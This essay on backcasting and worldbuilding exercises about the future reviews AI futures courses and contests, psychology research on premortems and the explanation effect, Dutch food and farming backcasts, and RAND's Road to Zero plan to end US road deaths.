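Students who finished the course could enter the AI Futures Challenge 2026, which offered $5,000 for the best world and five prizes of $1,000. Entry was open until 30 June to anyone aged 16 or over, and AI tools were allowed. *AI Futures Worldbuilding Course*, the challenge's web page, lists four criteria: imagination, ambition grounded in reality, coherence and hopefulness. The organisers define a hopeful future as one that is "meaningfully good without feeling naive". Rewarding hopefulness is reasonable in a contest meant to inspire people, but if a teacher used it for school marks, a student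 who thought a good outcome unlikely would have a reason to hide that opinion.

### Starting with hope, then studying harm

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI risk, spends less time on the futures students want. Early in its AGI Strategy course, students spend 20 minutes on the exercise *What future do you want?* After a unit on what drives AI progress, they spend 55 minutes mapping threats and another 35 ranking them. They can then spend at least 45 minutes studying one threat in depth: concentrated power, the gradual loss of human influence, pandemics, or the collapse of critical infrastructure.

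The next unit opens with five minutes on "What might success look like?" and continues with three layers of defence, meant to prevent dangerous AI training, constrain dangerous capabilities and withstand dangerous actions. Students finish by writing a personal action plan with the template in BlueDot Impact's *Make a plan*.

BlueDot's students learn about the threats before they turn to success, which makes it hard to overlook what could go wrong. Wagner, who read the other finalists' entries in the 2022 contest, thought many of the finalists had written histories of how alignment was solved without realising that it was a difficult problem.

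The drawback is that success may come to mean only that the defences held. A world could avoid every threat on the list and still leave most people poor. BlueDot's outline has no heading for a history of how the future that students wanted in the first unit came about. A teacher could add one by returning the first exercise to students at the end of the course. They would mark the parts of that future that the defences protect, then choose one of the other parts and work back from it.

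### What do students learn?

The organisers have published much more about what people made than about what they learned. One participant commented below Beatrice's *We made a course about AI, the future & hope*, the announcement of Foresight's course, that the first section was easy to follow and that crafting a vision of the future "felt really empowering". This comment reflects one person's satisfaction before the backcasting assignment.

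In the Future of Life Institute's *What if global challenges led to a more centralized world?*, two of the Cambridge researchers who entered the 2022 contest also recall enjoying their meetings, so much that the team made little progress for a long time. Each member worked on a separate part, and the team then had to make the parts fit together. They thought the disagreements had made their world more realistic, since it had no single clean story. This is encouraging for anyone planning group work, but all seven team members were already professional researchers, most of them in fields related to the task.

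Aguirre describes a 2019 worldbuilding meeting of 40 to 50 people, where participants imagined AI assistants with a legal duty to act in their users' interests, as doctors and lawyers must for their patients and clients. He says the idea led to two published papers, and doubts that the group would have thought of it otherwise. This example shows that the exercise can produce ideas experts find useful, but not whether it improves a beginner's reasoning.

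There is also some informal evidence about fear. Wagner, a contestant, was surprised at how dystopian many of the rival entries were. Many were gloomy about large corporations and the climate, even though the rules required a bright future. This is one person's opinion, but it suggests that people can follow instructions to be hopeful without feeling hopeful. The thesis on Boulding's workshops came closer to measuring a lasting effect.

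A school could run a better test without much money. A teacher could randomly assign 128 students to two groups of 64, with one group backcasting from a good 2035 and the other spending the same time writing exploratory scenarios. A week later, all the students would explain how an unfamiliar problem might be solved, and markers who didn't know which group each student was in would score the explanations. The study would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, which would place the average backcaster above 69 per cent of the other group. The school would need more students if it assigned whole classes instead of individuals.

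The school should measure hope separately from reasoning. In laboratory experiments, people who explain an imagined outcome tend to think it more likely, so a class could become more hopeful without having learned anything about the future. A follow-up three months later could check whether students had carried out their action plans.

### Marking the path and not the ending

One comment on the 2022 announcement contains a useful principle for marking. The commenter objected to entrants who reached a good future by "playing on easy mode", for example by assuming that alignment was simple or that AI developed at a convenient speed. Conditions that nobody in the story controls should be realistic, but the actions can be as difficult as the writer likes, because people can still aim for something difficult. One of the organisers agreed that good outcomes are more interesting when they come from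 people's choices than from luck.

A teacher could turn this into a mark out of 20. The scores below are for the invented student's answers about tenants, as written in the worksheet.

| What the teacher checks | Marks | The student's score |
|---|---|---|
| Two people could agree in 2035 on whether the vision had come true | 3 | 2: the target is clear, but someone has to define a "valid defence" |
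| Each step has an actor with the power and a reason to take it | 6 | 3: the office can pay for a trial, but nobody persuades the courts |
| Each event makes the next one more likely | 5 | 3: a trial could convince judges, if anyone published the results |
| The student identifies conditions that nobody in the story controls, and gives evidence for them | 4 | 1: the student mentions the landlords' software but gives no evidence about what it can do |
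| The student finds the weakest step and plans for its failure | 2 | 1: the crisis of 2031 has a remedy, but a refusal by the courts does not |

The student scores 10. None of the marks in the table depend on how pleasant 2035 is. A student who thinks the courts will probably refuse can say so without losing marks, as long as they explain in the history what would have changed the judges' minds. Students could also write down how likely they think their pathway is, and the teacher could leave that figure unmarked.

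To check the marking, the teacher could have everyone write a second history, from the same starting point to a bad 2035, and mark it with the same table. If the histories with good endings consistently score higher, students may be thinking harder about success, or the teacher may be marking hopeful histories more generously. A colleague could help determine which by marking a sample of both without seeing the first scores.

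AI tools can produce a fluent, coherent world in a minute, so the teacher also needs to hear students explain their own worlds. Five minutes per student is enough to remove one event from the timeline and discuss what changes. If the city cancels the 2030 trial, the judges have no results to look at in 2033, and the student has to find another way to convince them or move the date.

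## Does explaining success help people think better than explaining failure?

Psychologists have directly compared explaining success with explaining failure in only a few experiments. People who explained success were more confident afterward than people who explained failure, but showed no sign of understanding the problem better. There is a stronger case for explaining success as a first step, before considering obstacles. People who picture a goal and then the main obstacle to it tend to make more progress than people who don't, but researchers have tested this on diets and exams, not on the future of AI.

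Supporters say assuming an outcome helps people think of better reasons for it, and assuming a good one motivates them. Critics say this distorts their judgement. Both sides could be right about the same person, who might think of more causes, work harder and badly overestimate the chance of success.

### Thirty per cent more reasons

Much of the enthusiasm for looking back from an imagined future, which psychologists call prospective hindsight, rests on a single claim that it makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying why something will happen. The claim was made by Klein, who popularised the premortem, and is repeated in *The Perks of Imaginary Time Travel*, an article from STVP, Stanford's entrepreneurship centre.

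The figure comes from experiments that Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989, and Klein misinterpreted it. Collins points out in *The premortem* that people gave about 30 per cent more reasons, but the experimenters did not assess how good those reasons were. Someone who listed 13 reasons instead of 10 would fit the finding even if the extra three were worthless.

The usual instruction both moves the event into the past and makes it certain. To find out which change causes the difference, Mitchell and colleagues asked people to explain past or future events that were either certain or uncertain. Timing had little effect, but certainty had a large one. When people took an event as certain, they gave longer explanations, and more of their reasons were episodic, meaning that they described particular actions or incidents instead of general conditions. A second experiment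 suggested that certainty changes the kind of explanation people choose, not how long they spend on it.

Suppose someone has to explain how AI might halve the cancer death rate. They may answer that computers are getting faster and hospitals hold a lot of data. If they have to assume the rate has already halved and explain how, they are more likely to write that hospitals agreed in 2031 to pool their records. The second answer is more useful in a backcast because it includes an actor and a date, but it is no more likely to be true.

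So the past tense of the AI2050 question probably matters less than the instruction to assume the outcome, which participants have to follow. RAND's Rising Choir group spent much of its first hour disputing its 2045 scenario. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, the group had given up the assumption that makes the exercise useful.

Some evidence suggests that time matters in other ways. In *Temporal Perspective and Attributions* (1992), psychologists had people imagine succeeding or failing in the past, present or future, and concluded that the time setting affects how stable people think the causes are. *Prototypical prospection* (2012) reports, from four experiments, that people picture future events in a more typical form than they remember past ones. Memories have to fit what happened, including the odd details, but a history written from an imagined 2050 has no real events to fit, even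 if it is in the past tense. This may be one reason Boulding's workshops kept producing the same bright, green, sociable world.

### What premortems find

Researchers have tested explaining failure more often than explaining success. Collins describes the evidence for the premortem as thin, but it includes at least two controlled comparisons with other ways of reviewing a plan.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for H1N1 flu under five conditions. By Collins's account, students who did a premortem, imagining that the plan had failed, lost about twice as much confidence as students who listed pros and cons, or only cons. After the students thought of solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

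Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident before, and we can't tell whether they were because nobody carried out the plan. The later rise in confidence is just as hard to interpret. Some students may have had a better plan by then, while others may have felt that writing down a solution had dealt with the problem.

Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) came closer to checking the reasons themselves. They split 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Each team then had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had used only a contact fuse. The scenario came from a real project, so the experimenters knew which serious problems its planners had missed.

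A panel of senior academics scored the teams' work blind. According to Collins, the premortem teams found significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible, proposed more effective changes, and were better at finding problems the real planners had missed. This is much better evidence than a count of reasons, because the teams' answers could be compared with those known problems. But no team was asked to explain a success, so the study shows that a premortem can beat brainstorming, not that explaining failure works better than explaining success.

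A team can also identify a risk without changing its plan. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams (68 people in total) through year-long projects. On average, the teams listed 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. Excessive complexity was among the main reasons, yet surprisingly few teams simplified their games. A trial with 52 army cadets was more encouraging. The cadets worked in teams on timed field exercises and used a premortem for half of the exercises. With the premortem, they committed fewer fouls and became less fixated on their first plan, and they took no longer.

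EFCOG, an association of contractors at American energy facilities, reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years of work at the Savannah River Site. Its reviewers were enthusiastic about the risks the method had identified. But they were practitioners judging a technique already used on their own projects, and the review had no random assignment.

Part of the benefit may be social. Klein argues that projects fail partly because people who know about a weakness are reluctant to mention it. Collins retells one of Klein's examples, about software for military planners of air campaigns. During the premortem, a previously silent team member said the algorithms would not run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would fix this but had not wanted to bring it up.

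Explaining a success doesn't make it easier to speak up in the same way, since few people need permission to say that their team's plan will work. But in a group where most people expect AI to end badly, someone with a hopeful idea may keep quiet, and assuming success might make it easier for them to speak. This is a guess that the premortem studies don't test.

### Success and failure side by side

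Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, gave 53 students a plan for responding to an invented university email that warned of a security breach and gave everyone five days to change their password. Some students imagined that the plan had completely failed and explained why. Others did a "promortem", imagining that it had completely succeeded and explaining why, and the rest did an unrelated task. All rated their confidence in the plan from 0 to 100 before and after.

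Confidence fell further in the premortem group than in the others, with a reported effect of 0.81 standard deviations. Students who explained success did not differ significantly from students who did the unrelated task. The sample was small, with about 18 students per group if the groups were equal, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere between 0.1 and 1.5 standard deviations. Differences in students' ratings of how well they understood the plan fell just short of statistical significance.

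Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, ran a much larger comparison, with 2,345 people in four studies. Participants predicted basketball playoffs (937 people) or fantasy football results (708), set a health goal (615), or solved anagrams (85). After making a prediction or setting a goal, they imagined a good, bad or unspecified outcome and listed at least two reasons for it. In some studies, a comparison group skipped this exercise. Participants could then try to improve their results, for example by doing research or changing their prediction.

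The premortem reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining a good outcome. But people who explained a failure blamed it more often on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and less on their own skill or effort. The experimenters found no difference between the groups in whether people then took action.

This complicates the case for explaining failure. A backcast is supposed to draw attention to choices, and people who explain a success seem readier to give reasons within their own control, perhaps because they see their options more clearly or because they like taking credit. Staff at an AI company might explain a good 2050 by their careful testing and a bad one by a reckless rival. They would learn little from either history about what regulators have to do or about their own part in a race. The coloured dots on the British government's worksheet show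 how far each event is within a group's control, and they offer some protection against this if someone from outside the group places them.

The most favourable result for imagined success comes from a field experiment that STVP describes, which the Stanford professor Huggy Rao ran with more than 750 new employees of a large software firm. Some wrote, as if looking back, about why their first year had been a failure, others wrote about why it had been a success, and a control group wrote neither. A year later, people in both writing groups were more likely than the control group to have received a pay rise of over 10 per cent.

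STVP calls the findings preliminary and doesn't say how large the difference was. It also reports success and failure together, so the result suggests that looking back from an imagined future helps, but not whether it's better to imagine success or failure. If the result holds up, an hour spent imagining the end of the year is useful in either case. New employees also have a great deal of influence over their own first year, while hardly anyone has that much influence over the future of AI.

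### An explained outcome seems more likely

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that explaining an outcome makes people judge it more likely, which is called the explanation effect. Lee Ross and colleagues (1977) had people read case histories of psychiatric patients and explain an event from later in a patient's life, such as a suicide or a campaign for political office. The readers then learned that the event was hypothetical and that nobody knew what had really happened to the patient, but they still judged it more likely than other readers did. The same thing happened when readers knew from the start that the event was hypothetical.

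The last result is the worrying one for backcasting. Participants know that their good 2050 is imaginary, but the same kind of knowledge didn't protect these readers.

John Carroll (1978) found that just imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, people who imagined Jimmy Carter winning rated Carter's chances higher than people who imagined Gerald Ford winning. A second experiment, about a university football team's next season, had a similar result. Carroll's explanation was that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily it comes to mind, and an outcome they have just imagined comes to mind easily.

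People who learn a real outcome make a related mistake, which Fischhoff and Beyth call "creeping determinism": the event begins to look inevitable. They suggest that trying to explain an event brings to mind the facts that fit a coherent explanation. Scientific American's *The perils of hindsight judgment* describes an experiment in which people read about an event with several possible outcomes, and some of them learned which one was true. Those who knew had to estimate the chances as if they didn't. More than 70 per cent of them rated the true outcome as more likely than uninformed people did, and they also judged the details that supported it to be more relevant.

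Backcasting asks people to treat a hypothesis as true for hours. In a 1991 review, Derek Koehler proposed that people temporarily do this whenever they explain or imagine a hypothesis. Meanwhile, he argued, they interpret the evidence in light of the hypothesis and look for more that fits, and some of this persists when they return to judging whether the hypothesis is true.

Suppose that a health board's members think their county has a 30 per cent chance of saving most of the sight it now loses to diabetes. They spend a morning explaining how the county succeeded, as if it had already happened, and then put the chance at 45 per cent, though they have learned no new facts. The 15-point increase is an error produced by the exercise itself. If the members had also discovered that the medical school has six places to spare, some increase would be justified, but nobody could tell how much of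 the 15 points was due to that discovery.

The confidence may also carry over to other questions. In *Hindsight and Numeric Confidence* (Silverstein, 2025), 842 people practised judgement tasks. Those who practised with hindsight were more confident afterwards than those who practised foresight without feedback. The outcomes were known rather than imagined, so the result is a reason for caution about backcasting but not proof of harm.

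The effect shrinks when people also explain a different outcome. Koehler's review discusses several experiments of this type. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman (1995) later found that the other outcome need not be the opposite of the first, as long as it is plausible. Someone who has explained how AI halved the cancer death rate could reduce the effect by also explaining why the rate stayed the same, or why it fell by half with hardly any help from AI.

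Asking for too many alternatives can backfire. Most people can easily think of three ways to fail an exam but struggle to think of twelve, and they may take the difficulty as a sign that failure is unlikely. In an experiment with students, listing twelve ways to fail had much the same effect on expectations as listing three ways to succeed. An organiser who wants to restrain optimism should therefore ask each person for two or three good reasons for failure rather than a complete list. In a premortem, however, a long list is useful to the project manager, so groups can ask each member for a few reasons and then combine them.

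Some versions of the exercise already cover both outcomes. Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, describes a premortem in which half the group imagines that a decision led to disaster and the other half that it was "a roaring success". Everyone works alone and writes down the reasons. Because each person explains only one outcome, each half may become surer of its own story. Swapping tasks after twenty minutes would fix this by having everyone explain both.

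*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) uses a two-sided version with AI forecasters. Its prompt tells a language model to imagine that a forecasting question has been settled and that the consensus forecast was badly wrong. The model works backwards twice, once from a world where the consensus was too high and once from a world where it was too low, to find the assumption that turned out to be false in each. People could do the same with a backcast by explaining first why the 2026 consensus about AI was too gloomy and then why it was too hopeful.

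### Do pleasant futures make people work?

People who run hopeful exercises often expect hope to lead to action. The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen has studied when it does for more than thirty years. She distinguishes an expectation, which is a judgement that something is likely, from a fantasy, which is a pleasant daydream about it.

Oettingen and Thomas Wadden (1991) studied 25 women in a year-long weight-loss programme. Women who expected to succeed lost more weight, but those with the most positive daydreams about their slimmer selves lost about 11 kilograms less than those with more negative daydreams. Oettingen and Doris Mayer (2002) found the same pattern in graduates looking for work, students hoping to start a relationship, students before an exam, and patients recovering from hip surgery. For example, the graduates with the most positive fantasies received fewer job offers.

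These studies measured daydreams people already had, so something else about the daydreamers could explain the results. Heather Barry Kappes and Oettingen (2011) therefore assigned the daydreams at random. People who pictured an idealised future had less energy afterwards than people who pictured a less rosy one, judging partly by their blood pressure. The suggested reason is that a vivid daydream provides some of the satisfaction of success in advance.

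A what-went-right exercise differs from a daydream because participants have to explain how the good future came about, but parts of it come close to daydreaming. Boulding's participants spent hours imagining the world they hoped for before they began to remember its history, and the Future of Life Institute's contestants wrote stories about pleasant days in 2045. If Oettingen is right, people who stop before the explanation may feel better and do less.

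Her remedy is mental contrasting. A person names a wish, pictures the best result, and then pictures the main obstacle they face now. Someone who wants to get fit might first imagine running with their children and then imagine sitting down on the sofa after work. Many researchers add an if-then plan, such as "If I get home and want to sit down, then I will put on my running shoes."

Guoxia Wang, Yi Wang and Xiaosong Gai (2021) combined 21 studies of mental contrasting with if-then plans, with nearly 16,000 participants. The average effect on reaching a goal was 0.34 standard deviations, which would put the average person who used the technique above about 63 per cent of people who didn't. The effect was larger when somebody guided participants in person (0.47) than when they followed written instructions (0.28). An earlier meta-analysis of mental contrasting for health behaviour, by Ainslea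 Cross and David Sheffield (2019), found effects of 0.28 after up to four weeks and 0.38 after up to three months. These benefits are modest, but they come from many experiments.

The order seems to matter. In several experiments, Oettingen and her colleagues had some people picture the obstacle first and the wished-for future second, and this did not have the usual effect on commitment. Their explanation is that people see the present as standing in the way of a goal only if they already have that goal in mind. Decades earlier, Lippitt had similarly found that groups became discouraged when they began with a list of problems.

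Mental contrasting makes people try harder if they think they can overcome the obstacle, but people who think they can't tend to let the goal go. Although that is sensible when the goal is a part in the school play, it is less welcome in a workshop on AI, where participants may reasonably conclude that nothing they do will get two rival governments to trust each other.

In the explanation effect, explaining a success raises people's expectations of it, and in Oettingen's studies higher expectations go with more effort. The exercise might therefore motivate people partly by making them too optimistic. That may do little harm to a student deciding whether to revise, but a funder choosing between two research programmes needs an accurate estimate of each one's chance of success.

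Working backwards may have effects that don't depend on how pleasant the goal is. Jooyoung Park, Fang-Chi Lu and William Hedgcock (2017) compared students who planned backwards from a goal with students who planned forwards to it. When the task had many steps, backward planners were more motivated, felt less pressed for time and performed better. Jessica Wiese, Roger Buehler and Dale Griffin (2016) found that people who planned backwards expected their projects to take longer, which is usually an improvement because most people underestimate how long projects take. In both studies, people were planning their own tasks and knew the deadlines.

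### An order for a session on AI

Taken together, these experiments support the following order. No one has tested the whole sequence on AI.

1. **Write down a forecast, alone.** Each person puts a probability on the outcome before discussing it. The explanation effect can't alter a number that is already on paper.
2. **Explain the success.** Participants assume the outcome without arguing about whether it will happen, because certainty seems to produce the particular events and actors that a pathway needs.
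3. **Explain a different outcome.** Everyone gives two or three reasons why the goal was missed, or was reached in some other way.
4. **Find the main obstacle today.** It should be one that someone in the room, or someone they can reach, is able to do something about.
5. **Make an if-then plan.** "If the ministry has not published its testing rules by March, then I will send it our draft."
6. **Forecast again.** Anyone who has changed their number says which new fact changed it.

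Some steps have stronger support than others. Good evidence supports steps 4 and 5 when one person is pursuing a personal goal. Step 3 is based on laboratory studies of judgement, and step 2 on a finding about the kind of reasons people give. Steps 1 and 6 record people's estimates so that an organiser can see how far the exercise has moved them.

BlueDot Impact's course already comes close to this order, and the Foresight Institute's worksheet also asks for an obstacle after the good events.

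The results may not transfer to a group discussing AI in 2050, which controls little and will wait decades for an answer, whereas a dieter controls most of what matters and can step on the scales every week. Most of the experiments also involved people working alone. Keysor and colleagues compared individuals with groups in a second experiment, with 43 students, and found no significant difference in how much a premortem changed their confidence. That is mildly reassuring, but the sample was small and the plan was about passwords. A group can also make the explanation effect worse because each member hears several people explain the same success, which experiments on individuals wouldn't reveal.

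Researchers could avoid the long wait by using questions about AI that will be settled within a year, such as whether a certain country will pass a law on testing AI models. Some groups would backcast from the law's passage, some would explain its failure, some would do both in either order, and some would do neither. Each member would then estimate the probability that the law passes. Their score would be the squared difference between that probability and the result, counted as 1 if the law passes and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. A person who said 80 per cent would score 0.04 if the law passed (0.2 squared) and 0.64 if it didn't (0.8 squared).

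The questions would have to include plenty of laws that fail as well as laws that pass. Otherwise, a group that has become too hopeful might score well by luck. The researchers would also need enough groups, since eight people who have spent a morning together do not give eight independent opinions. Thirty groups of eight in each of the five conditions would require 1,200 people, which is more than most laboratories recruit but about half as many as Gandhi and colleagues recruited online.

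## Has planning backwards from a goal changed what happened?

Planners who backcast hope that people will act differently for years afterwards and that the world will be better for it. The evidence that this happens is thin and mixed. A researcher revisited three Dutch backcasting projects years later and found that two had led to new research, products or local plans, while the third had led to almost nothing. In the United States, about as many people die on the roads now as when RAND published a plan to end road deaths.

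### What would count as success?

In the invented county that wanted to save its residents' sight, the backcast has led to a decision if the health board pays for six training places in 2027. It has led to a network if the medical school, pharmacies and clinics are still working together in 2032. A rule requiring every pharmacy to offer eye photographs would be a policy, and fewer than 40 people losing their sight in 2050 would be the outcome.

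Residents care about the outcome, but it is the hardest of these results to credit to a workshop in 2027, because a new drug or better diets could also bring it about. The decision is much easier to trace because the board's minutes would record it, but it may not save anyone's sight.

Crediting the workshop with a change requires knowing what would have happened without it. A simple before-and-after comparison can be misleading, as American road deaths show. In 2025 they fell by more than 10 per cent in 13 states, according to estimates in the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). The estimated changes ranged from a 27 per cent fall in Iowa to a 26.5 per cent rise in Hawaii. If a state had held a backcasting workshop in 2024 and deaths there had then fallen by 11 per cent, the workshop might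 have seemed to be the cause, but deaths also fell by more than 10 per cent in a dozen states that hadn't held one.

A fairer test would compare states that held workshops with similar states that did not. If deaths fell by 11 per cent in the first group and 7 per cent in the second, the workshops might explain the four-point difference. But states that volunteer for a workshop probably already care more about road deaths. Assigning workshops to states at random would solve that problem, but governments rarely choose their planning methods that way.

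### Three Dutch projects, five to ten years on

Quist's *Backcasting for a Sustainable Future* (2007) examined what remained of three Dutch projects on food and farming. Dutch researchers had run several dozen participatory backcasts since the early 1990s, but earlier evaluations had mostly looked at the method or at what participants learned, and one had checked for effects after three years. Quist held about 30 interviews and traced which networks had formed, who had paid for them, and whether any institutions had changed how they worked.

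| | Protein foods | Shared land use | Household food |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it ran | Between 1993 and 1997 | Between 1993 and 1997 | 1998 to 2000 |
| What people imagined | Foods from non-animal protein replace much of the meat people eat | Farming shares land with nature, recreation and water management | Three different versions of sustainable eating at home |
| What continued | A university research programme, and new products from food companies | A programme in the Winterswijk region with 50 to 100 participants, and similar visions elsewhere | Two small sets of funding proposals |
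| What faded or met resistance | The agriculture ministry ended its support, and major food companies hesitated to invest | Company involvement stopped at research, and EU market policies conflicted with the vision | All three visions, once funders rejected the proposals |
| Money raised afterwards | About €6.5 million to €12.5 million | About €8 million to €17.5 million | Less than €0.2 million |

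The totals are the sums of Quist's estimates for each group of activities. They leave out some spending, such as small firms' regular investments in protein foods.

The protein project had the most definite goal. According to TU Delft, it aimed for the new foods to replace 40 per cent of meat by 2040, and 30 researchers from nine institutes worked on it. Later the dairy company Campina brought a meat substitute to market, and the caterer Sodexho developed others with a specialist producer. The agriculture ministry withdrew, partly because it considered the meat industry economically important. Replacing that much meat was bound to threaten the industry, so a backcast ought to anticipate this kind of obstacle.

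It is hard to say how much of this the backcast caused. Quist counts Campina's product among the signs of lasting change, but also lists the company's arrival among the outside events that helped. Vegetarian food was gaining market share anyway. In the household case, other people started similar initiatives unconnected to the project, which suggests some of the activity in the other two cases might also have happened without a backcast.

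In the land-use case, how successful the backcast looks depends on which spending an evaluator counts. Groups in other regions reused the approach, and Quist counts the €1 million to €2 million they spent on developing visions and plans. Carrying out those plans could cost far more, up to about €300 million where a plan became part of a national river programme. Quist leaves that sum out of the total. Including it would make the backcast look many times more successful, although the government had its own reasons to spend money on rivers.

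Even the two successes were small. After up to ten years, the activities were still niches, Quist's term for pockets of new practice in an otherwise unchanged system. The article that followed, by Quist, Thissen and Vergragt (2011), is titled *The impact and spin-off of participatory backcasting: From vision to niche*. Nobody can judge the protein project by its outcome until 2040.

The visions also changed. As new organisations joined the protein research, they adjusted its vision to suit their own missions. Quist sees this flexibility as useful, since a vision that people can adapt may hold a loose network together without anyone running it. But it also makes success easier to claim, because a vision can be counted as having survived for ten years even if it has gradually become a different one.

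Quist had worked on the protein project and had conducted the household one, which is a reason for caution about the favourable findings. However, he reports that the household project, his own, had almost no effect.

### What the lasting projects had in common

Quist links lasting effects to seven features of a project:

- senior people in the participating organisations protect it
- somebody champions the vision
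- participants are closely involved
- they contribute money or substantial free labour as well as attending
- the organisers concentrate on what will happen afterwards
- there is one vision instead of several
- a few key participants have a lot of influence

A strong focus on academic results got in the way. Outside events, which differed from case to case, also helped or hindered. For example, an outbreak of swine disease and a change in farm law affected the land-use project, and a supermarket price war affected the protein foods.

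Three projects are too few to show which of the seven features mattered. The household project had three visions, but it also lost its bids for funding, and either could explain why it faded. Funding is a strong candidate, because Quist thinks that without government money most of the later activities would have happened only on a very small scale or not at all. The Dutch government had also run the programme behind the two successful backcasts, so its interest in the subject may have led to both the backcasts and the money that followed.

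Participants in the household project had a large influence on the content of its visions, yet almost nothing came of them, which goes against a common belief about participation. In the other two projects, smaller groups had that influence, and only at certain stages. Organisers controlled the process in all three. Writing a vision together may make people like it more, but it doesn't give them the money to carry it out. Quist suggests giving a small group of key participants the most say and using a wider group to test and spread their ideas.

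### The Road to Zero

Most visions in the Dutch projects were hard to measure. *The Road to Zero* (Ecola, Popper and colleagues, 2018) started from one that anybody can check, which is that nobody in the United States dies in a traffic crash in 2050. RAND wrote the plan for a coalition managed by the National Safety Council, a non-profit. Its steering group included representatives of car makers, police chiefs, road engineers and campaigners against drunk driving.

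In RAND's 2050 scenario, people still crash, but they survive. Cars brake by themselves, roads separate opposing traffic, and speeds are low where drivers might hit someone on foot. Ambulance crews learn of crashes sooner and treat victims better. This could save many lives, because about half of the people killed in crashes do not die immediately.

The plan has three lines of action:

1. **Do more of what already works.** Governments pass and enforce traffic laws, redesign dangerous roads, reduce speeds and improve emergency care.
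2. **Speed up new technology.** Driver-assistance systems spread first, and fully automated vehicles follow.
3. **Put safety first.** People come to expect safe driving from one another. Engineers adopt the Safe System approach, which means designing roads so that an ordinary mistake doesn't kill anyone.

In the short term, the Road to Zero Coalition wanted stronger and better-enforced traffic laws, new resources for safety researchers and practitioners, and support for the people who design roads and vehicles. The Auto Channel's *Road to Zero Coalition Releases Vision for Eliminating Roadway Deaths by 2050* (2018) also describes widespread full automation as "still several decades away".

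These steps have an order, but checking progress before 2050 also requires numbers. The simplest yardstick is a straight line from the 36,835 deaths NHTSA reported for 2018 to zero in 2050, or about 1,150 fewer deaths each year. The line is an illustration and not part of RAND's plan.

| Year | Deaths | Deaths on the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 36,835 | 36,835 |
| 2021 | 43,230 | 33,400 |
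| 2023 | 41,025 | 31,100 |
| 2025 (estimate) | 36,640 | 28,800 |

In seven years the yearly toll has fallen by 195, or about half of one per cent. On the straight line it would have fallen by about 8,000. Because Americans now drive more, the death rate has fallen slightly more than the toll, from 1.14 to 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. The latest count, in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, is an estimated 16,750 deaths in the first half of 2026, 2.5 per cent fewer than in the same months of 2025.

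A straight line may be too strict, since a plan that relies on automated vehicles would save most lives late. But steady improvement alone won't reach zero. The 6.7 per cent fall in deaths in 2025 was the fifth largest since records began in 1975. If the country matched it every year until 2050, about 6,500 people would still die that year (36,640 × 0.933^25), and eliminating those deaths would require a new development near the end of the period.

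The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which had a seat on the coalition's steering group, has since proposed a nearer goal of cutting deaths by 30 per cent by 2030. IIHS wrote in *As Vision Zero hopes fade, a 5-year goal can help us reset* that, after years of rising deaths, the goal of zero seemed "little more than a noble idea". The person who pitched the new target explains in Streetsblog USA's *Does Vision Zero Need a Reset or Just More Political Will* (2025) that zero is "still the ultimate goal". A 30 per cent cut from the 42,514 deaths that IIHS gives for 2022 would leave just under 30,000. By 2025 the country was nearly halfway there. This goal is less inspiring than zero, but people will know in four years whether they have met it, when many of those responsible will still be in their jobs.

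### A bad plan, or a plan nobody carried out?

The death counts don't show what went wrong. Suppose a pathway assumes that fewer pedestrians will die once cities lower their speed limits. If cities lower the limits and just as many pedestrians die, the pathway was mistaken. If cities don't lower them, the pathway may have been sound, but the cities didn't carry it out. If a pandemic changes how people drive, neither the planners nor the cities are to blame.

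Several of the measures in RAND's first line of action have a good record. Laws on the drinking age and blood alcohol, together with education and enforcement, had already halved drunk-driving deaths in the United States. Sweden cut its road deaths by more than half after adopting the Safe System approach, but roads in most other rich countries also became much safer at the same time, so the approach can't explain the whole fall.

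A road-safety report from the National Academies, which advise the US government, says that recommendations from earlier studies of American road safety in general "by and large, were not pursued". Road deaths rose by 19 per cent between 2019 and 2021, during the pandemic, and some of the fall since then has only undone that increase.

The plan was partly at fault, along with the people who didn't follow it. A pathway should explain why legislators, companies and drivers would do what it requires of them. In Ecola and colleagues' 2050 scenario, they do so partly because Americans find road deaths less acceptable as they become rarer, so new safety rules meet less opposition. That is plausible, but it works only once deaths have started to fall. Deaths rose instead, so the pathway needed another reason for a state to pass an unpopular speed law in 2021.

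Planners can make this kind of gap easier to see. Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand transport agencies, recommends a road safety backcast in which planners estimate future deaths and injuries, work out how many would remain after the planned measures, and then look for further measures to prevent the rest. If a region expects 100 deaths a year and its plans would prevent 60, it has to find measures to prevent the other 40. If it can't, it knows before it starts that the pathway falls short.

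The Road to Zero has done well on the easier tests. The coalition has 2,000 member organisations and has paid for nearly 50 local projects, according to the National Safety Council's *The Road to Zero at 10 Years*. In Boston, nearly 5,000 drivers used an app that scored their driving, and speeding fell by 38 per cent. On two highways in Nevada, police used an AI company's predictions to decide where to patrol, and primary crashes fell by 18 per cent. But drivers who join a safe-driving contest may be unusually willing to slow down, and the projects are small. Even if each of the 50 saved ten lives a year, which would be remarkable, they would prevent 500 road deaths, or about 1.4 per cent of the 2025 total.

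The National Safety Council nevertheless writes that the recent progress is "not accidental" and credits the coalition with a central role. NHTSA announced the 2026 figures alongside its own new campaign of traffic enforcement and blood transfusions by ambulance crews. Quarterly deaths began to fall in spring 2022, six years after the coalition formed and four years before NHTSA launched that campaign. The coalition and the campaign may both have saved lives, but the national totals can't show how many.

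### How much of this applies to AI?

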